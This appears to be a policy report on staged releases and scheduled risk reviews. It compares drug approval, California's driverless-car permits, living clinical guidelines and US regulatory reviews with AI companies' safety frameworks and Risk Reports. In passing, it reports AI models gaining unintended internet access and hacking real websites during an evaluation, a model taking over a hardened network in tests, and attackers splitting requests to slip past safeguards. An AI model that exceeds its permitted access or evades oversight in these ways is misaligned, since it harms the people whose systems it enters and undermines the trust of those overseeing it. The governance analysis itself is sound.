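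EMA had more success with PRIME, a scheme launched in 2016 that gives the makers of promising drugs early advice and faster review. It covered 62 products by December 2020. *Biomodifying the ‘natural’* describes PRIME as relatively uncontroversial. By contrast, some critics accused EMA of using the adaptive pathways pilot to stretch conditional authorisation further than the European Parliament had allowed. Others faulted the pilot for leaving out payers, who decide which drugs a health service will fund.

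At least one drug from the pilot reached the market. Zynteglo, formerly LentiGlobin, is bluebird bio's gene therapy for the inherited blood disorder beta-thalassaemia. The company credited both PRIME and adaptive pathways with easing its approval, according to Citeline's *EU Hat Trick For Bluebird’s Beta-Thalassemia Gene Therapy*. The drug received a conditional authorisation in May 2019. EMA's *Zynteglo* gives the authorised group as patients aged 12 or over who depended on transfusions, did not have one particular genotype, and were suitable for a stem-cell transplant but had no matched related donor. The authorisation still covered only that group in March 2022, when the European Commission ended it at bluebird's request. The company had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons, so the second stage of wider access did not happen.

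In principle, payers could share the risk of a first stage by linking the drug's price to how well it turns out to work. Bouvy, Sapede and Garner (2018), in *Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in the Context of Adaptive Pathways*, found that such deals were uncommon for conditionally authorised drugs between 2006 and 2016. *Adaptive Pathways: Possible Next Steps for Payers* describes one practical obstacle, which is concerns that national computer systems cannot reliably collect clinical data from routine care.

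### What a first stage has to answer

Starting with few users limits how many people a mistake can hurt. To find the mistake, a developer also needs an exit test, which sets out in advance which results would lead it to widen, maintain or reduce access. Without one, a first stage with no reported problems becomes a reason to expand, even if no one was looking for the right problem.

Data from the first group must also be relevant to the next group. Suppose a company first offers a coding model to 200 vetted security firms. If the model sometimes deletes files by accident, the firms will probably notice, and the company can fix a fault that would also have affected other customers. But the company will learn almost nothing about criminals, because the vetting was meant to keep them out. Stricter vetting makes the first stage even less informative about misuse after an open release. A company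 that wants to learn about misuse needs a middle stage in which it picks ordinary customers at random from a waiting list and monitors them closely.

The size of the stage matters as well, and the right unit to count depends on the harm. Suppose that one session in 50,000 ends in a serious accident that the company's monitors would catch. A first stage of 1,000 users with 100 sessions each produces 100,000 sessions, so the company should expect about two accidents. If sessions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

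$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.86.$$

That is a reasonable first stage for accidents. Now suppose that the harm depends on the person, and that one user in 10,000 will try to commit a serious crime with the model. The number that counts is then the 1,000 users, and the chance that they include even one such person is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.095.$$

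If one user in 10,000 would try to use the model to commit a crime, the company would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. More sessions from the same people don't raise that chance. If the company sees no problems in a first stage of 1,000 users and then opens the model to ten million people, it should expect about a thousand would-be criminals among the ten million.

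### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits for driverless cars in stages, under rules it revised in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the car and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

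The mileage is a clear exit test but a weak one. Slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so even a car ten times as deadly as ordinary traffic would very probably complete both phases without killing anyone. Most of the decision therefore rests on the safety case and the DMV's own judgement. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules leave undefined, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. (A company that wants to run a robotaxi service must also satisfy the state's utilities commission.)

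The test miles are more informative about common problems. Manufacturers have to report collisions, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with the miles driven. Hard braking happens often enough in 50,000 miles to compare cars, but this surrogate measure is useful only if cars that brake hard more often also crash more often.

The rules also require a manufacturer to get a modified permit for any of seven specified changes, from the level of automation to the days of operation, because earlier evidence may not carry over. Covington notes that a modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements, so companies may have to plan for the delay.

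The DMV can also narrow access by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. On 11 November 2026 it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on California freeways because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the agency called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already halted freeway rides in the state over safety once that year. The company said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In effect, the DMV returned Waymo to the first stage on freeways without changing its permission for city streets. An agency that could only suspend the whole permit might have waited longer to act.

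KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo must correct the problems before the restriction ends. Even many more miles on city streets could supply little of the evidence it needs, because freeway construction closures don't occur there.

### Restricted releases of AI models

The best-known staged release of a language model is OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

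Outside researchers studied the models in the meantime. In November OpenAI reported that readers in a Cornell University survey had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. It also reported that its own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But this was not very reassuring, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch them. OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its strategy again after six months, but it had not said which results would stop the release. It alone decided when to widen access, and it could not have narrowed access later, because nobody can recall published weights.

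More recent releases restrict who may use a model. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations to use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity do security work that the ordinary safeguards might block. When OpenAI's monitors flagged a user's activity as a possible cyber risk, it switched that user to an older model, and the user could regain access by verifying their identity.

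An identity check vets customers and may deter criminals, but admitting more people because more have passed it doesn't show OpenAI how often verified users cause harm. To learn that, OpenAI would have to count incidents among those users and compare the rate with a limit set beforehand.

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to selected partners, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It said a general release of models this capable would depend on better safeguards, but did not specify how good the safeguards had to be.

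This stage was mainly a head start for defenders. The natural test for ending it is the share of serious flaws that the partners have patched, which Anthropic could measure without learning anything about misuse. The evidence behind the stage also changed while it was under way, because the partners received the newer, more capable checkpoint. Unlike the DMV's stages, which bind every manufacturer in California, Anthropic's did not bind other developers. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which, with its safeguards off, took over a hardened network in AISI's tests.

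## Assessments that are updated as evidence arrives

After each stage of a staged release, someone has to update the risk assessment with the results. People who write clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat a condition, face the same task whenever a new trial appears. Most rewrite the whole document every few years. Since about 2018, some have instead maintained *living guidelines*, for which a standing team searches for new research on a schedule and revises individual recommendations within months.

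### How a living guideline works

The team first gathers the existing studies on each question in a systematic review, and a panel of clinicians and patients turns the findings into recommendations. *Living evidence and guidelines*, from Australia's national health research council (NHMRC), describes the cycle that follows. The team searches the research databases again, usually every three to six months, screens the results and judges whether any new study could change a recommendation. If one could, the team adds its data to the evidence, convenes the panel and publishes the revised advice. If a small study agrees with the current advice, the team puts it on a surveillance list and tells readers about it.

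Judgements about which studies matter are open to bias, because a panel attached to its advice can call a contrary study too small. NHMRC therefore wants the threshold set in advance. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) offers several options. A team can wait until new trials have enrolled a set number of patients, until certainty in the evidence rises or falls, or until the estimated effect reaches an agreed size, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Any threshold leaves a backlog of unused studies, so the team also needs a timetable for clearing it. Adding each study as soon as it appears avoids the backlog, but it takes more work, and repeated analysis raises the risk of a false positive.

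Continuous searching takes a lot of work, and the handbook recommends it only for questions that meet three criteria. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, new evidence must be likely to change the advice, and that evidence must be expected soon. Statins for preventing heart disease don't meet the second criterion, because the existing trials agree so well that another would hardly alter the advice. Many rare diseases don't meet the third, because nobody is running the trials, even though doctors badly need answers.

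A topic can leave the living mode when it no longer meets one of the criteria or when funding runs out. The handbook also suggests that a guideline can hardly be called living if its team has not searched for and reviewed new evidence for more than six months.

The pace of updates can change. At the peak of the pandemic, the team behind Australia's COVID-19 guideline searched for new evidence every day and its panels met weekly. Later it kept daily searches only for the most urgent questions. By 2022 the guideline had reached version 57.

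Australia's stroke guideline took longer to settle on a schedule. Its team began with monthly searches across all 88 topics, then asked the clinicians involved how often searches were needed. The 33 who responded gave 57 assessments of individual topics. They wanted continual updating in 49 of these, but monthly searches in only three. Their most common choice was yearly searches, with 17. The team kept the monthly searches but involved the panels every six months instead of every two or three, unless a critical study appeared. Searching takes little work compared with the rest of the cycle, so a team can do it often and save the experts' time for results that might matter.

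### Dating each recommendation

A conventional guideline has one publication date, but its contents go out of date at different speeds. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews of medical treatments until new evidence changed an important result, for example by changing the size of a main effect by at least half or revealing a new harm. The median time until this happened was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews needed updating within two years of publication. 7% were already out of date when published because important evidence had come out after the last search, so the date of that search is more informative than the publication date.

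Recommendations also go out of date at different rates. Of 113 sampled from four Spanish guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year and 78% after four. Reviewing all of them only after four years would have been late for about one in five and of little benefit for the rest.

Living guidelines therefore update each recommendation separately. Each one has its own search schedule, and the guideline states which recommendations are living and which are static. The consortium suggests numbering versions like software, so that a change from 2.1 to 3.0 means some advice has changed, while a change from 2.1 to 2.2 marks a smaller update, such as a new search that did not change the advice.

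The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has measured how long its COVID-19 recommendations lasted before it updated or withdrew them. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked on relevant unfinished trials every month. The analysis treated recommendations that were still unchanged when the study ended as having lasted at least that long.

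The median recommendation lasted 739 days. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days, while advice on other treatments, such as breathing support, lasted 775. Recommendations based on quantitative studies lasted 321 days, and those based on expert consensus lasted 739.

These figures measure how long NICE left recommendations unchanged, which may differ from how long the advice was right. The committee had based 1,074 of the recommendations on consensus, with no study cited, and new trials rarely overturn advice of that kind. When NICE withdrew a whole guideline, that also counted as the end of every recommendation in it. The same few lifespans, such as 354 and 775 days, recur across unrelated categories, which suggests that NICE often changed or withdrew recommendations in batches. The gap between drug advice and other advice is probably real, though, because researchers were running so many drug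 trials.

After deciding that a recommendation needed changing, NICE took an average of 29 days to publish the change or withdraw the advice, and 38 days for recommendations based on quantitative studies. McFarlane and colleagues attribute this speed to a panel that NICE could convene at short notice and to the reuse of data from other organisations.

### When the updates stop

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, published 25 living reviews on COVID-19. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that 20 were still labelled as living in June 2023. By then, the review teams had never updated 13 of the 25 and had updated only four more than once. Six teams had planned updates every four to six months, and one of them kept to its schedule.

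De Silva and colleagues then compared 16 of these 20 reviews with the list of trials kept for Australia's COVID-19 guideline. The reviews had dealt with 118 relevant trials but missed another 119 that looked eligible. Nobody knows how many of the missing trials would have changed a conclusion, but when teams updated a review, the conclusions changed in at least six of 12 cases.

Some of the delay came from Cochrane's own editing. Before October 2021 it published 18 of 19 submitted versions within three months. It published none of the next 13 that quickly, and 10 took more than six months. Of the 119 missing trials, 49 appeared while a finished review was waiting for publication.

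The authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed also gave more ordinary reasons. Their funding ended, and they went back to their usual jobs as the pandemic eased. Some thought their conclusions still held, or that the treatment no longer mattered, but Cochrane's website gave them no way to tell readers. "Nobody knows what we are thinking", one said. Only one of the 20 reviews gave readers access to studies found after publication. Readers could not tell whether a review was unchanged because its conclusions still held or because its authors had abandoned it.

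The problem extends beyond Cochrane and COVID-19. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury et al., 2023) examined the life cycles of such reviews across medicine. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini et al., 2026) gives the main results for the 76 reviews in that survey. Of those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None carried a notice that its authors had retired it.

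Some teams do keep updating their reviews. The Pan American Health Organization updated its living review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, and the evidence grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review with 30 rounds of searching and three full updates.

Much of the work of checking guidelines against new evidence changes no recommendations. In the stroke guideline, new studies had led to changed recommendations in only eight of the 44 topics the clinicians assessed, with revisions under way in six more. Checking the Spanish guidelines took 43 people about 1,170 hours. They retrieved 39,136 references, and of the 668 that were relevant to the sampled recommendations, only 69 could have required a change. A search that changes nothing still gives doctors more reason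 to trust the advice, but it is hard to keep volunteers and funders interested in that result.

The old method also exhausts the people who use it. *Towards a new model for producing evidence-based guidelines* (McDonald, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with Australian guideline developers, who described their teams as overwhelmed and fatigued. One team had to screen more than 100,000 abstracts for a conventional five-year update. Software can now do much of the screening, but it helps less with publishing updates. Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 34 automated tools for living evidence, only one of which helped with that step.

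More recent rules aim to make it clear how and when a living review will end. Under the *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a 2024 reporting standard, authors should state in advance how they plan to retire a review from the living mode, or say that they have no plan. According to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, the medical journal *The BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which the editors and authors consider whether to continue.

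### Living assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is probably the nearest equivalent in AI risk to a clinical guideline. It gives governments a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the group published two shorter "Key Updates", one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

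These updates reached governments months before the next edition, but each was a separate document on a broad theme. Readers had to work out which statements in the January edition were no longer accurate. In a living guideline, the old statement would have had a new date and a note of the change.

A risk assessment for a single model can be organised more like a living guideline if its author writes it as a safety case, the kind of structured argument that California requires for driverless cars. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, break such a case into claims, the evidence for each claim, and the arguments that connect them. Their "continuous-evolution pattern" is a template for systems that keep changing. The main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and the developer supports it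 in three ways:

- It shows that the update went through a formal change procedure, with a way to return to the previous version.
- It compares the new version with the old one on safety tests and finds no statistically significant decline.
- It tracks safety performance indicators, which are running measures linked to particular claims, and shows that they stay within limits set beforehand.

Every piece of evidence has a timestamp and a link to the system version it came from. If an indicator crosses its limit, the developer can see which claim is in doubt and which evidence needs replacing. The links also help a company that builds its product on someone else's model, because the supplier may change the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

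The comparison between versions is the weak part. Suppose that the old version's true failure rate on safety tests is 2% and the new version's is 4%. If the developer runs 200 tests on each, a standard significance test will detect the doubling only about one time in five. Running fewer tests makes the decline even harder to detect, so a developer that tests less is more likely to pass. It would be safer to make the developer show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, as Lee and colleagues do in their template for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces. Even then, several small declines could each stay within the margin but add up to a large one, so the developer should also compare every version with the one it originally approved.

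The pattern also sets no review date for individual claims, and an indicator can stay unchanged because it measures the wrong thing. For instance, if criminals learn to split an attack into harmless-looking requests, the number of blocked attempts may even fall. Lee and colleagues' one case study, of an AI system that scores bids for government contracts, used a different template, so this one has not yet been shown to work in practice.

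### Five claims with five review dates

The coding model from the start of this report, approved in January to work inside customers' networks, shows how review dates could be added. The company divides its risk assessment into five claims:

| Claim | Evidence in January | Sign that the claim has failed | First review | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop at least 90% of cyber jailbreak attempts | Red-team test | A weekly test with newly circulated prompts falls below 90% | February | Monthly |
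| No freely downloadable model is as good at breaking into networks | Scores on the same simulated network | A downloadable model matches the January score | March | Every two months |
| With its safeguards on, the model cannot take over a hardened network unaided | Twenty runs on a simulated network | Any complete takeover | April | Quarterly |
| The model does not enter other companies' systems unasked | Simulated coding jobs | One confirmed case | April | Quarterly |
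| The company can cut off any customer within an hour | A timed drill | A drill takes longer than an hour | Next January | Yearly |

The intervals are illustrative, but their order follows from what could make each claim false. Attackers trade new prompts every week, whereas the cut-off procedure should change only when the company rebuilds its systems. On this schedule, the company would carry out 27 reviews of single claims a year, compared with 60 if it reviewed all five claims every month. Reviewing all five every six months would take only ten, but the jailbreak figure could then be six months old when somebody relied on it.

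One date for the whole assessment would also hide how quickly some part of it is likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of holding for three months, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59.$$

However, some of the claims depend on others. The test of whether the model can take over a hardened network used January's safeguards. If those safeguards fail their check in February, the company can't wait until April to reconsider the network claim, because the evidence for it came from a better-protected system than the one now in use. Each claim therefore needs a list of the claims it relies on, so that when one fails, the company reconsiders every claim that depends on it.

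Cochrane's experience suggests that the company will intend to keep its assessment up to date but lose interest, probably when its staff move on to the next model. It should give each claim a named owner and a budget that lasts until the model is retired. Each claim should also show when somebody last checked it, even if the check changed nothing. If the company misses a check, it should mark the claim as lapsed so that customers don't mistake an abandoned assessment for a stable one.

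Even a perfectly maintained assessment informs people without making them act. NICE can revise its advice on a drug in a month, but the revision does not take the drug off the market, and doctors may keep prescribing it. The company could likewise mark a claim as false and leave the model running, so the approval has to tie each claim to the permission it supports. For example, if the claim about other companies' systems fails, the model loses its network access the same day and gets it back only after a review.

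## Reviews on a fixed date

A named owner and a budget keep an assessment current while people still care about it, but a fixed review date should work even after they lose interest, because the decision comes up again without anyone having to ask. US agencies have promised such reviews for decades. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examines how many of those promises had any result.

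One survey covered 32 federal initiatives to revisit existing rules, most of them at agencies that deal with health, safety or the environment. Only five combined a promised re-evaluation with an effort to gather new evidence for it, and so counted as planned adaptation. Those five dealt with air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

### Promises without reviews

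More than half of the 32 initiatives failed a more basic check of whether they had happened and had changed any substantive rule. Six were official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had ever carried out such a review. Some reviews may have happened without leaving a trace, but a review that nobody can find afterwards puts little pressure on an agency.

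Presidents of both parties also ordered reviews. Jimmy Carter told agencies in 1978 to re-examine their rules periodically, and Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton issued similar orders. In 1992 George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to review all its existing rules. Only Bush's review produced a public account of its results. An economist who had advised on it later wrote that he found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted.

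Other initiatives were real but incomplete. McCray and colleagues call one failure "changing without learning", in which an agency amends or scraps a rule without trying to find out what effect it has had. The opposite failure is "learning without changing". The federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on whether its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used a study to adjust a rule. An AI company would be changing without learning if it raised a risk threshold because the old one had become inconvenient, and learning without changing if it published a careful new assessment every quarter but ran its models as before.

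Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid reviews. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone review old ones. An agency that reverses itself can look weak, and firms may resist spending money to comply with a rule that could soon disappear. Firms may prefer even a rule they dislike to one that keeps changing. In the programmes that worked, the pressure to review rules came from outside the agency, usually from Congress, and the people who reassessed the evidence were separate from those who decided what to do about it.

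A panel at the National Academies used to update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and minerals about every five years. After its core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995, it could hold a review only when enough sponsors agreed to pay for one.

### Air quality

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress required it to review each limit every five years, starting in 1980. EPA's research staff first compile what is known about a pollutant's health effects. A committee of outside scientists then checks that the document is complete and accurate. After that check, EPA's policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency. The scientific check is done outside the office that runs the pollution programme, which makes it harder for officials to skew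 the evidence towards the limit they want.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. But by 2009 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits, tightening some and relaxing others.

The reviews helped most with controlling particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people breathe. EPA at first measured all suspended particles because the early concern was visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles had the strongest links to illness, so EPA changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later set limits for those under 2.5. Much of the research was planned to inform upcoming reviews. Congress gave EPA more money for it than the agency had requested, and the National Research Council helped direct a ten-year programme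 towards the largest gaps in knowledge.

The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation to clean-air rules, and one analyst attributed 90% of that share to particulate matter. By these estimates, particulate matter accounted for about two-thirds of the total, although such figures are very uncertain.

McCray and colleagues argue that the schedule itself encouraged the research. Few people will pay to study a question an agency has settled for good, but a known review date gives researchers and their funders a reason to have results ready.

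EPA's late reviews did less harm than equally late reviews of an AI model would. An overdue air-quality review leaves the old limit in force, which still protects people, though perhaps not enough, while an overdue review of an AI approval leaves the permission in force. Outsiders could also sue EPA for missing its deadline, because the deadline was in a statute. An AI company that sets its own deadline can't be sued for missing it unless a law makes the deadline binding.

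### Anthropic's first schedule

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic had to repeat its evaluations every three months to notice when this happened.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round of evaluations three days late. It wrote that the delay had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The next version of the policy extended the interval between rounds to six months.

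The three-day delay made no difference to anyone's safety, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself, but it responded by doubling the time allowed. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that quarterly deadlines had led teams to run evaluations frequently but less thoroughly. The company also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. This is a serious defect, because a test that understates what a model can do is misleading however often the company repeats it.

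Whether six months was too long depends on how fast models were improving. METR's time horizons were then doubling about every seven months, and by late 2026 they were doubling every 3.6 months. The growth over six months at the earlier rate is almost the same as the growth over three months at the later one:

$$2^{6/7}\approx 1.8,\qquad 2^{3/3.6}\approx 1.8.$$

By this measure, a company would have had to halve the time between reviews by the end of 2026 to keep the capability gain between them the same as in 2024. The 2024 policy partly corrected for this by also requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that counts both computing power and better algorithms.

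### The change to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic commits itself only to the first.

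Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It also said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

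The main scheduled review is now the Risk Report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models together, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

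Each report describes the situation on a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this rule in version 3.4, in July 2026, so that its staff would not have to work last-minute changes into a long document. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model fits that description, so the deadline does little to speed up the determination itself.

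In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report, and any goals it missed on its published safety roadmap. If it began using a riskier model internally between two reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Few companies routinely assess their past decisions in public.

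The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust have to give explicit approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway. In the air-quality programme, by contrast, outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide.

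An outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory in two situations: when the Trust requests it, and when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

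The policy sets no penalty for a late report. Employees can report a breach anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to commission an outside check about once a year of whether it follows its own procedures, so somebody would probably record a missed deadline. In the meantime every model would stay in service, because approval continues by default, although this rule isn't written in the policy.

### The first two reports

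Anthropic has kept to this schedule so far. It published the first Risk Report with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline. The third is due by 14 February 2027. Between these scheduled reports, Anthropic also published a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest the rule allowed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The gap can get much longer before the next report. If Anthropic publishes that one on the last permitted day, readers will until then be relying on a general assessment that is seven months old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows in that period by a factor of

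$$2^{7/3.6}\approx 3.8.$$

The separate analyses of new models fill part of this gap, but they help less with changes in safeguards, attackers' skill or how the company uses its models.

In the second report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). (A misaligned model is, roughly, one that pursues aims its developers would reject.) Anthropic repeated the higher rating in the system card, or safety documentation, for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

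Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had activated its stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, so the gap was almost certainly still open when the first Risk Report came out in February. A scheduled review can miss a fault this large, but the next one at least gave the company an occasion to correct the account.

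Scheduled reviews did not uncover everything in the August report. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models gained unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records.

Outside reviewers have examined parts of both reports, although the policy did not yet require it. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in both. In May 2026 it published two reviews of the February section, one of the text it first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Mowshowitz points out that the Trust could have requested a formal review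 of the August report but did not. He thinks it should do so next time.

METR published its review of the August section on 5 November, almost three months after the report. Anthropic had written that AI progress was speeding up "by less than a factor of 2"; a factor of 2 would put it over the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Readers of the public version would not have known that the figure was so close to 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

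Five days later Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In Anthropic's view, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. The company had promised to publish more soon, but on 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages.

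Perhaps the most important finding of the year about Anthropic's own risk came out between two Risk Reports, in a document written for investors. The policy's rules for publishing between reports apply to individual models, but this finding was about the pace of the whole company. It is also unclear whether the finding makes outside review of the next report compulsory, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold include such a review but the detailed rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed it.

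### Other developers

Other companies also began with numerical schedules and then moved away from them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to evaluate its models whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The April 2025 version tied evaluations mainly to new releases and significant changes in a model or its use. That suits a company that releases models often, but an old model can go without re-evaluation while it stays on sale and attackers get better at misusing it.

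In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model after its main training run. The company planned to set a warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level of capability that a model should not be able to go from one to the other before the next evaluation.

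This is a sensible way to choose an interval, and it shows what a company has to change if progress speeds up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and time horizons double every six months. With evaluations six months apart, the alarm has to be at 8 hours or lower. If horizons start to double every three months, they can grow fourfold between evaluations, so the company has to lower the alarm to 4 hours or evaluate every three months. In its 2025 revisions, Google DeepMind dropped the fixed intervals but kept the early alarms, and said it could test more often if progress made its safety margin too small.

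### Schedules in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

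Under the law, a developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but this may not cover every promise a company makes. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a late Risk Report might not break the law unless that document set the same deadline.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The current definitions depend on the amount of computing used in training, and could go out of date if developers later build equally capable models with less. But the legislature is free to ignore the recommendations, so the yearly review could easily become another that identifies problems without leading to changes.

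The European Union has a more detailed schedule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models must assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it.

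They also write a Model Report for each such model, which explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. If it plans a change to the model that would undermine the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

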